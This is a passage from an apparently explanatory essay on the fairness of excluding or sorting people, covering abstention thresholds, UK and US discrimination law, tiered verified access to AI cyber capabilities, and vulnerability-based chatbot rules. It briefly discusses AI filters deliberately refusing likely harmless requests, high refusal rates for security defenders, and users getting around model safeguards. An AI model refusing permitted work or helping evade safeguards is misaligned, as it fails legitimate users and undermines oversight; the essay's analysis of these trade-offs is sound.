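- On the sentence pairs, its accuracy rose from 65 to 75 percent by the point where the model answered only half of all cases. The next-worst group went from 77 to 95 percent, so a gap of 12 points became a gap of 20.

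They also compared each model with an imaginary one that gave the same number of right and wrong answers but spread its abstentions at random, without regard to group. The real models did substantially worse for the weakest group than their imaginary counterparts.

Abstention can make a group worse off. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 people in one group and 40 of 100 in another. The answers it is least sure of are about equally likely to be right or wrong, so suppose abstention removes ten right and ten wrong answers from each group. The first group then has 70 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and its accuracy rises from 80 to 87.5 percent. The second has 30 right and 50 wrong, and its accuracy falls from 40 to 37.5 percent. Abstention doesn't help the second group because the model is confident in most of its wrong answers there.

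Jones and colleagues found a partial remedy in a training method called group DRO, which aims for good accuracy on the worst-served group instead of the best average. When models trained this way abstained, accuracy improved for every group. The method requires developers to know which group each training example belongs to, and many don't. The experiments used datasets already known to mislead models, so they show that abstention can widen gaps between groups, but not how often it does so in lending or medicine.

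### Why a neutral threshold may be unlawful

Sargeant and colleagues argue that an entropy threshold of 0.7 bits could breach the UK's Equality Act 2010 even though it applies to everyone and doesn't mention race or sex. They examine consumer credit and predictions of reoffending, and assume in both cases that the model advises a human who makes the final decision.

In the credit case, past discrimination has left some groups with noisier or incomplete credit histories, and some applicants have too little data for any prediction. The model tends to be less certain about these groups, so a uniform threshold sends more of their applications to manual review. These applicants wait longer, and the result depends more on which loan officer reviews the application. Two people who are equally likely to repay may go through different procedures because the model had less data about people like one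 of them.

The reoffending case is less clear-cut. Sargeant and colleagues expect uncertain predictions to be more common for women and people from racialised communities, so judges would sentence more of them without a model's help. But sentencing without a model is the normal procedure, and some defendants may be better off without a score. Studies of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score defendants' risk from 1 to 10, found that it overestimated the risk for Black and Hispanic people and put too many women in high-risk groups. Sargeant and colleagues accept that whether abstention harms a defendant depends on how well the judge decides alone.

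They think a claim of direct discrimination would probably fail. British courts have generally required a very close match between a proxy and a protected characteristic, like that between pregnancy and sex. Entropy depends on the quality of the data, conflicts in the information and how well the model fits, so its link to race or sex is too loose.

Indirect discrimination is the more promising claim. A claimant would have to show that the abstention rule puts her group at a particular disadvantage, and Sargeant and colleagues argue that being sent more often to a slower, less consistent process is enough. The lender would then have to justify the rule. Reducing mistaken refusals is a legitimate aim, but the lender would need evidence that its staff make fewer mistakes than the model on uncertain cases. It would also have to explain why it did not choose a less burdensome alternative, such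 as recalibrating the model or using different thresholds for different groups.

A lender could argue that manual review does not disadvantage applicants. If trained staff review uncertain applications within a day and approve as many as the model would have, the applicants seem to have lost nothing. The claim is much stronger against a lender whose manual reviews take weeks. One suggested alternative, setting a separate threshold for each racial group, also carries a risk. It treats applicants differently because of race, which looks like direct discrimination, and the Act offers no general defence to that.

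Public bodies also have to look for such problems before anyone complains, because the Act's public sector equality duty requires them to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. Private lenders have no equivalent duty. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached the public sector duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that a police force buying a prediction tool should ask the supplier how well it is calibrated for each group.

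### Showing the prediction with a warning

Sargeant and colleagues prefer an alternative they call selective friction. The software shows every prediction and adds a yellow flag when the entropy reaches the threshold. The officer handling the applicant at 0.75 would see "low risk" with a warning that the model is unsure. Nobody goes into a separate process, and the officer keeps a prediction that may be useful despite its uncertainty. Sargeant and colleagues think a court is more likely to find a flag proportionate because it is less drastic than withholding the prediction.

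Sargeant and colleagues draw this conclusion about the law, but they are much less sure that warnings lead to better decisions. People often follow a model's advice even when it is wrong, so an officer may refuse a loan because of a "high risk" prediction, even if it is flagged as uncertain. They worry most about the opposite mistake, where the model makes a favourable but uncertain prediction and the flag prompts a cautious or prejudiced officer to overrule it. The applicant is then refused a loan that the model alone would have approved, because of a warning meant to protect her.

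Officers could also use the flag to accept good applicants whom the model has underrated, but the evidence that they would is weak. Sargeant and colleagues cite Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), who found that most human overrides of an algorithm were no better than random or favoured people who were already advantaged. A minority of decision-makers outperformed the algorithm, but nobody has worked out how to identify them in advance. This finding also counts against abstention, which leaves the same people to decide with even less information.

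American courts have already tried written warnings. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS at sentencing but required five warnings with each report. One was that some studies had raised questions about how the tool classified minority offenders. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that these warnings make judges more sceptical, because judges have little ability to evaluate a risk tool and the score influences them once they have seen it. Warnings also lose force if they appear too often. If designers set a low threshold to be safe, the system will flag a large share of cases and staff will learn to ignore the flags.

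A company might also adopt warnings to avoid legal safeguards. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, certain safeguards apply only to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". A lender could show a clerk the model's warnings and argue that the safeguards no longer apply, even if the clerk approves whatever the model suggests. Sargeant and colleagues recommend that organisations record the entropy, whether a warning appeared, and the person's reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the model. They expect that requiring reasons will protect best against rubber-stamping, but they want more research on which records improve decisions.

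The worst failures that Jones and colleagues found were wrong predictions made with high confidence. Abstention or a warning would not have fixed them, because the software withholds or flags a prediction only when its confidence is low. A hospital or lender that relies on an uncertainty threshold therefore still has to test its high-confidence predictions separately for each group.

### Keeping dangerous capabilities from most users

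When a company excludes users to protect other people, it restricts what those users can do instead of what a decision-maker sees about them. Anthropic, for example, offers the same underlying AI model in two forms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the form available to any paying customer. Safeguards check requests about cybersecurity and biology, and a less capable model answers the ones they flag. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the other form, which is available to organisations vetted through the company's verification programmes. Anthropic's reason is that people could use the model's full abilities to carry out wide-reaching cyberattacks or build biological weapons.

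Most customers therefore keep the product but lose some of its capabilities, with a weaker model as the fallback. This mainly affects people whose honest work resembles an attack. Security researchers, for example, look for the same software flaws that criminals use to break in, but they do it so that someone can repair them.

OpenAI has a similar system for cybersecurity, which it launched as a pilot in February 2026. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in code may come from the code's owner, who wants to fix them, or from someone who plans to exploit them. The programme therefore relaxes the restrictions for people who have verified their identity. Verification includes a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI now calls the programme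 Daybreak and divides it into two tiers, Blue and Red. Anthropic has three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Company and tier | Who can apply | What approved users get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Help with incident response, malware analysis and checking vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Help with authorised attacks that test a system's defences |
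| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Help with authorised, high-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, and specialised cyber models |

### Why conduct is not enough

Anthropic's safeguards judge conduct by checking each request to Fable, but a filter that checks only the request has to treat attackers and defenders who send the same request alike. Allowing ambiguous requests helps attackers, and blocking them obstructs defenders. This weakens the objection to these programmes that a company should judge people only by what they do, not who they are.

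Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set its filters to block some requests it knew were probably harmless, because this made it less likely that a harmful one would get through. Anthropic made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and acknowledged that the refusals would frustrate users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. Identity checks can reduce these refusals, because they let a company answer the same request differently depending on who sends it.

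The threshold formula for people at risk also works for people who might harm others. B is still the benefit that an ordinary user loses by being excluded, but D is now the damage to others that exclusion would prevent. The threshold for the chance of misuse is B / (B + D). If D is 10,000 and B is 1, the threshold is about 0.01 percent, or one user in 10,000. If 1,000 of a million applicants are malicious, the average risk is 0.1 percent, ten times the threshold, so a company that knew nothing more about them would exclude them all. Identity checks that stop 95 percent of the malicious applicants and wrongly reject 10 percent of the others would admit 50 malicious users and 899,100 legitimate ones. The average risk among those admitted would be about one in 18,000, which is below the threshold, but the checks would also exclude 99,900 people who would have done no harm.

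These figures are invented, but they illustrate what a company needs to know. D should include only the damage that attackers could not do with other tools. In February, OpenAI predicted that many capable models would soon be widely available, including some with weights that anyone can download. As that happens, excluding people prevents less harm, while the honest researcher still loses the best tool. B also includes benefits to third parties, because a researcher who cannot use a model may fail to find a flaw in a hospital's software. The companies can reply that even a short delay is valuable, because it lets defenders repair flaws before attackers get similar tools.

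### Institutions before individuals

Both companies reserve their more permissive tiers for organisations. A freelance researcher can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access but not for Red Team Access, however good her record. To justify this, Anthropic would have to show that organisations misuse the model, or lose control of it, less often than verified individuals with similar skills. Neither company's programme page gives figures for misuse or for how many legitimate applicants the company turns away.

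Anthropic would probably reply that an organisation can offer assurances that a person working alone cannot. Red Team applicants must confirm that they run background checks on staff, control the devices they use and restrict outgoing network traffic. An in-house team must also confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. The need for such assurances is a good reason to require these controls, but a weaker reason to require an organisation, since an expert working alone could meet some of them. Small firms without the usual accreditations can still qualify if they have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates, and provide public information about their services and evidence of recent work.

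Anthropic has also selected organisations by how much they need protection. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* quotes the company as saying that a successful attack on any partner's code "could be catastrophic", and reports its claim that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. If every extra user adds some risk, it makes sense to admit the organisations whose protection helps the most people. Under this criterion, Anthropic could exclude a small charity it has no reason to distrust.

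OpenAI started from a different principle. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published in April, said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promised "clear, objective criteria". OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) still described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations.

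OpenAI's rules have since moved closer to Anthropic's. Individuals can no longer apply for Daybreak Red, though some have access as an exception, and even approved organisations need separate permission for the most advanced cyber model. OpenAI says on its current help page that it considers applicants' identity, risk, intended use and ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. Judging who will strengthen an ecosystem is subjective, unlike checking an ID, and is likely to favour well-known firms. OpenAI could reply that its April promise concerned broad access to defensive tools, which Daybreak Blue still offers, and that stronger models justify stricter selection.

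OpenAI's troubleshooting page makes its verification process harder to defend. If verification fails, support staff cannot override the result or give details of the checks behind it. The company also admits that after an error in the process, it removed some people's access and told them to reapply with no guarantee of success. OpenAI has a reason for secrecy, since a detailed explanation could help impostors. But it could still publish how often it rejects applicants and how often it later reverses its decisions, which would help outsiders judge the system without helping impostors.

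### Countries and owners

Nationality and location are cruder criteria because they are weak evidence about any one person. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Fortune (2026) reports that officials feared users could get around the models' safeguards. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30.

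The government, not Anthropic, would have to justify that order by showing that foreign nationals as a group were much more likely than Americans to misuse the models, and that a narrower measure would have failed. Its best argument is that officials had to act before they knew how serious the weakness was. That may justify a restriction for a few days, but it would be just as good a reason to restrict all users.

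OpenAI's Daybreak programme is also unavailable in some regions, which OpenAI attributes to its requirements for identity verification and eligibility. If the problem is that OpenAI cannot check documents from a particular country, it has a practical reason for the exclusion and need not claim that people there are dangerous. But it should then open the programme to them once it can check their documents.

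Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations from using its products if they are controlled from places where it does not offer them, such as China, wherever those organisations operate. This includes any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called it the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China.

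Anthropic argues that the law in authoritarian countries can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if their staff object. If so, Anthropic can learn little about the risk from a Singapore subsidiary's good conduct, because the order would come later and from outside the subsidiary. Anthropic could monitor the subsidiary's requests, but it could not see what the parent company did with the answers. The risk of legal compulsion is a better reason for looking beyond conduct than any argument from nationality, because it explains how the owner could cause harm. The rule applies to companies, and it does not bar a Chinese citizen who works for an American or French firm.

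Anthropic would still have to show that such pressure is common enough to justify excluding every company of this kind. Its announcement says that subsidiaries have been using its services but gives no example of one passing anything to a government. Anthropic could reply that intelligence services do not publicise such cases, and that if it waited for proof, it would be acting after the damage was done.

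That reply is convincing for advanced hacking tools but much less so for a chatbot that answers customers' emails, and the rule covers Anthropic's services in general. Anthropic also justifies this breadth by saying that excluded firms could use its models to improve their own AI and compete with companies from the United States and allied countries. Some readers will want to prevent that too, but doing so protects Anthropic's business as well as the public. To defend the rule purely as protection for others, Anthropic would need to explain why it could not sell these firms its less capable models and withhold only the dangerous capabilities, as it does for most other customers.

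## The case against sorting people by group, even to protect them

People who object to sorting by group as such believe a company can wrong a woman by turning her away because of her sex, even if it means well and its figures are right. They can accept that some groups face greater risks than others, and even that a particular exclusion prevents more harm than it causes. They object that the threshold formula treats a person's sex or age as just another piece of evidence about her risk, when she is entitled to be judged as an individual.

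American employment law contains a detailed version of this argument, because employers have had to defend rules in court that were well meant or based on accurate group averages. The two leading Supreme Court cases predate modern machine learning, but both concern rules that a program could easily apply.

### Women and lead at Johnson Controls

Johnson Controls made batteries from lead, which can harm a foetus. Justice Harry Blackmun (1991) writes in *International Union, UAW v. Johnson Controls, Inc* that in 1977, before changing its policy, the company warned women about the risk and had them sign a statement that they understood it. The company said then that not every woman who can become a mother wants to, so treating them all as future mothers would appear to be illegal discrimination.

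Five years later the company replaced the warning with a ban. Between 1979 and 1983, eight employees became pregnant with blood lead levels above 30 micrograms per decilitre, the level the federal workplace safety agency seemed to regard as critical for workers planning a family. The company barred all women capable of bearing children from jobs that exposed them to lead, and from jobs that could lead to such work through transfer or promotion. It counted every woman as capable unless she had medical documents proving otherwise.

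The workers who sued included Mary Craig, who had herself sterilised to keep her job, and Elsie Nason, a 50-year-old divorcee who lost pay when the company transferred her. Donald Penney also sued. He had asked for leave to lower his lead level because he intended to become a father, and the company had refused.

The company said it was protecting children who could not protect themselves. It rejected a narrower ban covering only pregnant women because a woman may absorb lead after conception but before she knows she is pregnant (EEOC, 1991). A federal appeals court sided with the company by seven votes to four. It reasoned that a policy with such a benign purpose was not really sex discrimination, so it applied the more lenient test for neutral rules.

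All nine Supreme Court justices voted to reverse that decision, and five agreed on the reasons. Blackmun wrote for those five that "the absence of a malevolent motive" does not make an openly discriminatory policy neutral. He said a court should look at the terms of the rule instead of the employer's reasons for adopting it. Johnson Controls let fertile men decide whether to risk their reproductive health and gave fertile women no such choice, although there was evidence that lead also damages men's reproductive systems.

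Since the rule openly classified workers by sex, the company could defend it only as a genuine occupational qualification. Blackmun held that such a qualification must concern a worker's ability to do the job, and that fertile women made batteries "as efficiently as anyone else". The Court had once let Alabama reserve some guard jobs in violent men's prisons for men, because a guard's sex could affect her ability to keep order and so endanger other people. The safety of a future child doesn't depend in this way on a worker's ability to make batteries. Blackmun wrote that "decisions about the welfare of future children must be left to the parents", not to their employers.

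Justice Byron White agreed that the company had not proved its case, but thought another employer might. He objected that under Blackmun's reading a company could not exclude even pregnant women from a workplace highly toxic to their foetuses. He also pointed out that a mother who accepts the risk cannot sign away her child's right to sue. This objection is serious because the child has not agreed to the risk, whereas an adult gambler who ignores a warning mainly risks his own money.

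The majority answered partly that Congress had left the decision to parents, and partly that employers had a better way to protect children. The safety agency had found no basis for keeping women of childbearing age out of lead work. Instead, it had required protective measures in the workplace, which it expected to minimise the risk. Blackmun thought an employer could use a ban on women to divert attention from its duty to make the work safe. A chatbot company would be open to the same criticism if it shut out depressed users without correcting the replies that harmed them.

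The ban was also very broad. Blackmun cited national figures showing that about 9 percent of fertile women become pregnant each year. At that rate, a ban on 1,000 women would affect about 910 who would not become pregnant that year. The yearly figure understates the company's problem, since at the same rate about 61 percent of the women would become pregnant at least once in ten years. But one dissenting appeals judge thought that most pregnant workers would have less than 30 micrograms of lead, and that most of those with more would still have healthy children. Nobody had shown that any of the eight babies had a birth defect.

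Justice Antonin Scalia thought such figures irrelevant. Under the statute, he wrote, it would not matter if every pregnant woman in these jobs put her child at risk. If Johnson Controls had owned a model that predicted pregnancies perfectly, it could have barred far fewer women, which would answer the complaint that its policy was too broad. But each woman it barred would still have lost her job because of pregnancy, and Congress had defined that as a form of sex discrimination.

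### Pensions and the accurate average

In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), both sides accepted the employer's statistics, which showed that its roughly 2,000 female employees would live a few years longer on average than its 10,000 or so male employees. Men and women of the same age, seniority and salary received the same monthly pension, so the average woman's pension cost more. The department therefore took 14.84 percent more from women's pay than from that of comparable men.

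Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the Court, held that this was sex discrimination. He wrote that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" for disadvantaging someone it does not fit. Many of the women would die younger than the average man. Those women would have taken home less pay throughout their careers and received nothing extra in retirement.

The department replied that it could not know which women would die early. If everyone contributed the same amount, men as a group would subsidise women as a group, which seemed unfair to the men. Stevens answered that people who share insurance always subsidise one another. Healthy workers help pay for the medical care of sick ones, and unmarried workers for the pensions of married ones. In his view, "nothing more than habit" made the subsidy from men to women seem less fair than these other subsidies. He added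 that actuaries could surely find differences in life expectancy between races, but Congress had ruled out classifying employees by race as well.

The men's subsidy would have been small. If men and women earned the same on average, a single rate that raised the same total would be:

(10,000 × $100 + 2,000 × $114.84) / 12,000 = $102.47

Under a single rate, each man would pay $2.47 more and each woman $12.37 less. If there were equal numbers of men and women, the single rate would be $107.42, and each man's increase would be three times as large. The women's claim to equal treatment would be just as strong, but meeting it would transfer more money from men to women.

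Stevens still allowed some use of sex in calculating pensions. An employer could set aside an equal sum for each worker and let her buy the largest pension available on the open market, where an insurer might still offer a woman less per month. The Court also cancelled the refund that lower courts had ordered, because such sudden bills could ruin pension funds and harm people who had done nothing wrong.

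### A date of birth in a hiring program

Johnson Controls and the Los Angeles department applied their rules openly, but a company can build a rule into software without disclosing it. In a lawsuit announced in May 2022, the EEOC (2022) alleged that iTutorGroup, three companies that sold English lessons to students in China, had programmed their recruitment software to reject older applicants. When the case settled, the EEOC (2023) said the software rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and that the companies turned away more than 200 qualified applicants in the United States. The companies agreed to pay $365,000.

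No court decided whether the allegations were true. The *Consent Decree* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, 2023) records that iTutorGroup denied all of them and settled without admitting any. The company also argued that its tutors were independent contractors, whom the federal age statute would not protect.

If the EEOC was right, iTutorGroup's program discriminated by sex as well as age, since it would have rejected a woman of 57 and considered a man of 57 with the same record. The agency's account does not suggest that the company meant to protect older tutors. Even if it had wanted to spare them from teaching in the middle of the night, US time, that motive would not have made the rule neutral after *Johnson Controls*. The company would have had to show that age was a genuine qualification for teaching English online, and the Court reads that exception as narrowly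 for age as for sex.

The alleged rule came to light after one applicant applied twice. Legal Dive reports that, according to the EEOC's complaint, the software immediately rejected her when she gave her real date of birth. About a day later she sent the same information with a more recent date of birth and received an interview offer.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that discrimination can be easier to prove in software than in people, because an investigator can change one fact about an applicant and run the program again. Nobody can do that with a human recruiter, who may lie about her reasons or not know them.

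The argument also covers models that learn their own rules. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the screener, the program that scores applicants, from the trainer, the program that builds the screener from past data. A company has to choose the trainer's data and what it should predict. If the company keeps records of these choices, a court can examine them, even if the finished screener contains no readable rule about age or sex.

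Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require companies to store the training data and other components and make them available for examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. The tutoring applicant could run her own test only because the software responded quickly and did not detect that she had applied before. She also had to suspect that her age was the problem, whereas the other rejected applicants may have assumed that they were not good enough.

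### Does the rule demean people?

Someone could accept these decisions as interpretations of statutes and still ask why a well-meant and accurate rule wrongs anybody. In *It's Not the Thought That Counts* (2005), the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman notes that people draw distinctions all the time, often harmlessly. She rejects the common view that bad intentions make some of these distinctions wrong. In her account, discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, that is, treats them as having less moral worth than others.

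Whether a distinction demeans someone depends on its social meaning and on the power of whoever draws it. For example, a school can seat pupils by surname without demeaning anyone, but seating them by race in a country with a history of segregation is demeaning, even if the head teacher only wanted a quick way to fill the hall.

Hellman's account explains well what was wrong at Johnson Controls. Blackmun observed that concern for women's children had historically been an excuse for denying women equal work. Given that history, a company that trusts men but not women to weigh a risk treats women as less capable of running their own lives, whatever its managers feel. Hellman's account also explains why some well-meant exclusions offend more than others. If a betting company closed the accounts of everyone with bipolar disorder to help them, it would be acting on the assumption that a diagnosis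 makes people incompetent, which people with mental illnesses have long had to live with.

*Manhart* fits Hellman's account less well. Living longer is not a mark of inferiority, and a woman could resent the higher pension contribution without feeling that her employer looked down on her. A defender of Hellman's view could reply that lower take-home pay demeaned women at a time when many employers already valued their work less. But it is also reasonable to see the higher contribution as mere bookkeeping. Hellman's account needs a way to settle such disagreements, and a designer cannot measure a rule's social meaning as she can measure its error rate.

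It is also unclear how a secret rule could demean the people it excludes. If iTutorGroup's software worked as the EEOC alleged, most rejected applicants never learned of the age cut-off. One answer is that an insult behind someone's back is still an insult, and the people who wrote the rule would have known what it implied about older teachers. This answer is less convincing when a model learns to avoid selecting older people without anyone noticing, because nobody has expressed anything about them until someone discovers the pattern and decides to leave it in place.

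### Does the rule ignore people's choices?

Benjamin Eidelson, a law professor at Harvard, argues in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) that discrimination is wrong in itself when it shows disrespect for someone's standing as a person. He divides that standing into equality and autonomy, where autonomy is the capacity to shape one's own life.

An argument from autonomy challenges the reasoning in *Manhart*. Stevens wrote that the statute forbids treating people "as simply components" of a racial, religious, sexual or national class, and later justices used the phrase to argue that government should ignore race. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Eidelson complains that the justices have barely explained what treating a person as an individual involves. He argues that a decision-maker must take due account of what a person's self-defining choices reveal about her, but need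 not ignore true and relevant facts about her group. His earlier *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) likewise denied that the duty rules out generalising from past cases.

On this account, the Los Angeles pension rule was wrong because it considered only sex. A woman who smoked heavily paid the same higher rate as one who had never smoked. Stevens noted that men's heavier smoking might explain a significant part of the difference in life expectancy. If the department had adjusted each contribution for smoking and kept a smaller extra charge for women, it would have partly met Eidelson's objection but still broken the law as Stevens read it.

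Johnson Controls did worse by this standard. Under its 1977 policy, a woman could decide whether to take a job with lead exposure based on her own plans for having children. After 1982 the company disregarded those plans and asked only for medical proof of infertility. It treated a woman who had firmly decided against children, or Elsie Nason at 50, the same as a woman who hoped to conceive that month. A woman could change the company's answer only by choosing to be sterilized, as Mary Craig did.

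Sometimes respecting people's choices requires looking at their group. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a college that uses recommendation letters, where biased teachers write weaker letters for students of one race. A model with data on race may learn that these students get better college grades than their letters suggest and adjust its predictions, while a model without that data would not correct for the bias. Eidelson makes a similar point about interpreting someone's record in a society with racial bias. A ban on all group data would therefore leave some people's achievements undervalued.

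Eidelson accepts that a society's conventions can give racial distinctions disrespectful meanings, which brings him closer to Hellman. But he regards those meanings as contingent, and thinks courts that enforce colourblindness should do so with regret.

His account leaves open how much a company must find out. A gambling website may know only a customer's name, date of birth and bets. Asking about her family, debts and plans would help it understand her choices better, but many customers would rather be sorted by age than answer. The duty is most useful where the company already has the evidence. For example, an employer who has an applicant's CV has little excuse for rejecting her because of her date of birth without reading the CV.

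### Age limits for children

The *Consent Decree* bars iTutorGroup from asking applicants for their date of birth before offering them a job, but allows it to ask whether they are over 18. The second question also sorts people by age, but hardly anyone would call it an insult.

Neither philosophical account condemns age limits for young children. A casino that refuses a nine-year-old does not treat her as worth less than an adult, since most people understand that she only has to wait until she is older. It also ignores little evidence of choices that define who she is, because she has had little chance to make any. If a company excludes children because they judge some risks badly, it is relying on a real difference that will disappear as they grow up.

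Older teenagers are a harder case. A 17-year-old may have a job, settled convictions and several years' experience of serious writing. When ChatGPT for Teens refuses to help with her short story about suicide, it doesn't take those facts into account. On Eidelson's account, that counts against the refusal, even if the danger to other teenagers justifies it. On Hellman's account, talking down to teenagers would be more objectionable than giving them a slightly narrower service and explaining why.

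Another defence of age limits is that everyone passes through the same ages, so a limit at 18 restricts each person for the same years of life. A rule based on race or sex does not even out over a lifetime. Boni-Saenz's *Age, Time, and Discrimination* discusses "lifetime egalitarianism", which judges equality over whole lives.

On its own, the defence that everyone passes through every age would also excuse a rule against hiring tutors over 60, since everyone who lives long enough turns 60. A better reason to distinguish the two rules is that a 15-year-old will get access in three years, while a tutor rejected at 60 will remain excluded. The defence is also weaker for new technology. Today's adults did not have chatbots at 15, so those who set the limits give up nothing comparable.

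### Vulnerable groups and vulnerable situations

Many rules for protecting users rely on lists of vulnerable groups, such as minors, older adults and people with psychiatric diagnoses. In *Situating Vulnerability* (October 2026), Xu, Ji and colleagues argued that companies should not use such lists to decide who may talk to emotionally responsive chatbots. They object that a list can never be complete, because there is always another group that could reasonably be added, such as carers, refugees or the recently bereaved.

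The groups also overlap. Xu and colleagues imagine a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. If the software has separate rules for older, ill and isolated people, it can apply the strictest rule, which gives the least service to the person with the most troubles, or the first rule that matches, which is arbitrary.

Vulnerability also changes. Someone who was coping in January may not be in March, after a divorce or a lost job, and a company that classifies users when they sign up will miss this. A person who is hard to mislead may still become attached to a chatbot very easily. Xu and colleagues also argue that the label itself does harm, because it marks people as fragile and gives the company an excuse to overrule what they say they need. An articulate user in serious trouble, meanwhile, may get no protection because she belongs to no listed group.

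One proposal is that a chatbot should respond to vulnerable situations, defined by the user's condition, the content of the conversation, the pattern forming in the relationship and the design of the product. Suppose a user says that his neighbours are plotting against him. The chatbot does not need to decide whether he has psychosis to recognise that agreeing with him could strengthen a false belief. It can acknowledge his fear without agreeing that there is a plot.

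Xu and colleagues would still let group membership raise a user's starting level of protection, but not determine who may use the service. They think this higher starting level is essential for minors. A child may learn from thousands of ordinary conversations that a friend is always available and never disagrees, and no single message would reveal the problem.

That concession brings their proposal closer to current practice. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s is the kind of rule they reject, because age alone decides access. ChatGPT for Teens is closer to their model, since it lets teenagers use the service with more protection. But they want evidence about the individual to be able to change that starting level of protection, and ChatGPT for Teens doesn't give a mature 16-year-old the adult version based on how she talks.

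### The costs of judging each person separately

A defender of group rules can reply that someone would have to assess each person individually. An age check takes a moment and gives the same answer whoever runs it. A review of someone's maturity or state of mind takes longer, and a company with millions of users would have to automate it or make people wait. In *Johnson Controls*, White recalled that the Court had allowed employers to consider group rules where it was "impossible or highly impractical" to deal with people individually. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that current systems cannot reliably do everything their proposal requires.

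Individual assessment is also more intrusive. To judge each woman separately, Johnson Controls might have had to ask about her contraception and her marriage. A chatbot that looks for vulnerable situations has to examine everyone's conversations. Xu and colleagues try to limit this by having the system infer as little as possible and let each assessment expire. But they also say that unhealthy attachment builds gradually and can be seen only over many conversations. To detect it, the company would have to keep a record of how each user's relationship with the chatbot changed over time, and that record could become the lasting label that Xu and colleagues want to avoid.

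Users can evade both methods. Xu and colleagues point out that users of group-based systems lie about their age and learn which disclosures lead to restrictions. A system that relies on what people say in conversation may be even easier to evade. A teenager who notices that the chatbot gives more cautious answers when she mentions self-harm can stop mentioning it, but then she loses the help as well as the restriction. An identity document check is harder to evade by changing what one says.

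Discretion can also reintroduce prejudice. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research showing that implicit bias has the most effect when people decide without a fixed structure. If staff judged which 60-year-olds seemed energetic enough to teach, they might reject as many as a written age cut-off would, and the rejected applicants would find it harder to prove why.

These replies are strongest when a group rule places little burden on the people it covers and the alternative is to question them about their private lives. They are much weaker when someone loses her job because of the rule, or when the company ignores better evidence it already has. They hardly matter when one easy safeguard can protect everybody. Without such a safeguard, a company can keep the group rule and let people request exceptions, but then the people it has already excluded must prove the rule wrong.

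## The case for judging exclusion by what the excluded would prefer

Granting exceptions on request puts the burden on the people a rule excludes. Some computer scientists put it on the designer instead. In their view, a company may treat a group differently if the group does at least as well under its own rule as it would under any other group's. By this standard, a separate chatbot for teenagers is fair if they do at least as well with it as they would with the adult one, even if the two services are not equal.

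The idea comes from the economics of fair division. Two people have divided a cake fairly if neither would rather have the other's slice, even if one slice has more icing and the other more fruit. Economists call such a division envy-free.

### Preferred treatment

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, turned this idea into a test for software. Suppose a lender uses one model for men and another for women. Let θ_z be the model for group z, and let B_z be the group's benefit, meaning the fraction of its members who get the favourable outcome, here a loan. The lender offers preferred treatment if:

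B_z(θ_z) ≥ B_z(θ_z′) for all groups z and z′

If the women's model approves 40 percent of women, the men's model must not approve more than 40 percent of those same women. The lender must also check that men would not do better under the women's model.

Zafar and colleagues show the appeal of separate rules with an imaginary set of men and women and two pieces of data about each person. One piece predicts well for women and the other for men. The most accurate single rule rejects every man. If the designer also requires equal success rates, the best single rule achieves them by rejecting qualified women. Separate rules, each using the data that predict well for its group, accept more men and more women than the equal-rate rule does and make fewer mistakes.

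They then tested the idea on 20,000 computer-generated cases. Separate models were right 87 percent of the time but narrowly failed the test, because one group's model gave the favourable outcome to 16 percent of its members, while the other group's model would have given it to 20 percent of them. A small adjustment fixed this with no loss of accuracy. A single model with equal success rates was right only 57 percent of the time. The unadjusted separate models also failed on all three real datasets, which covered reoffending, income and police stops in New York. A group can therefore do worse under its own rule than under the other group's, so separate rules need to be checked.

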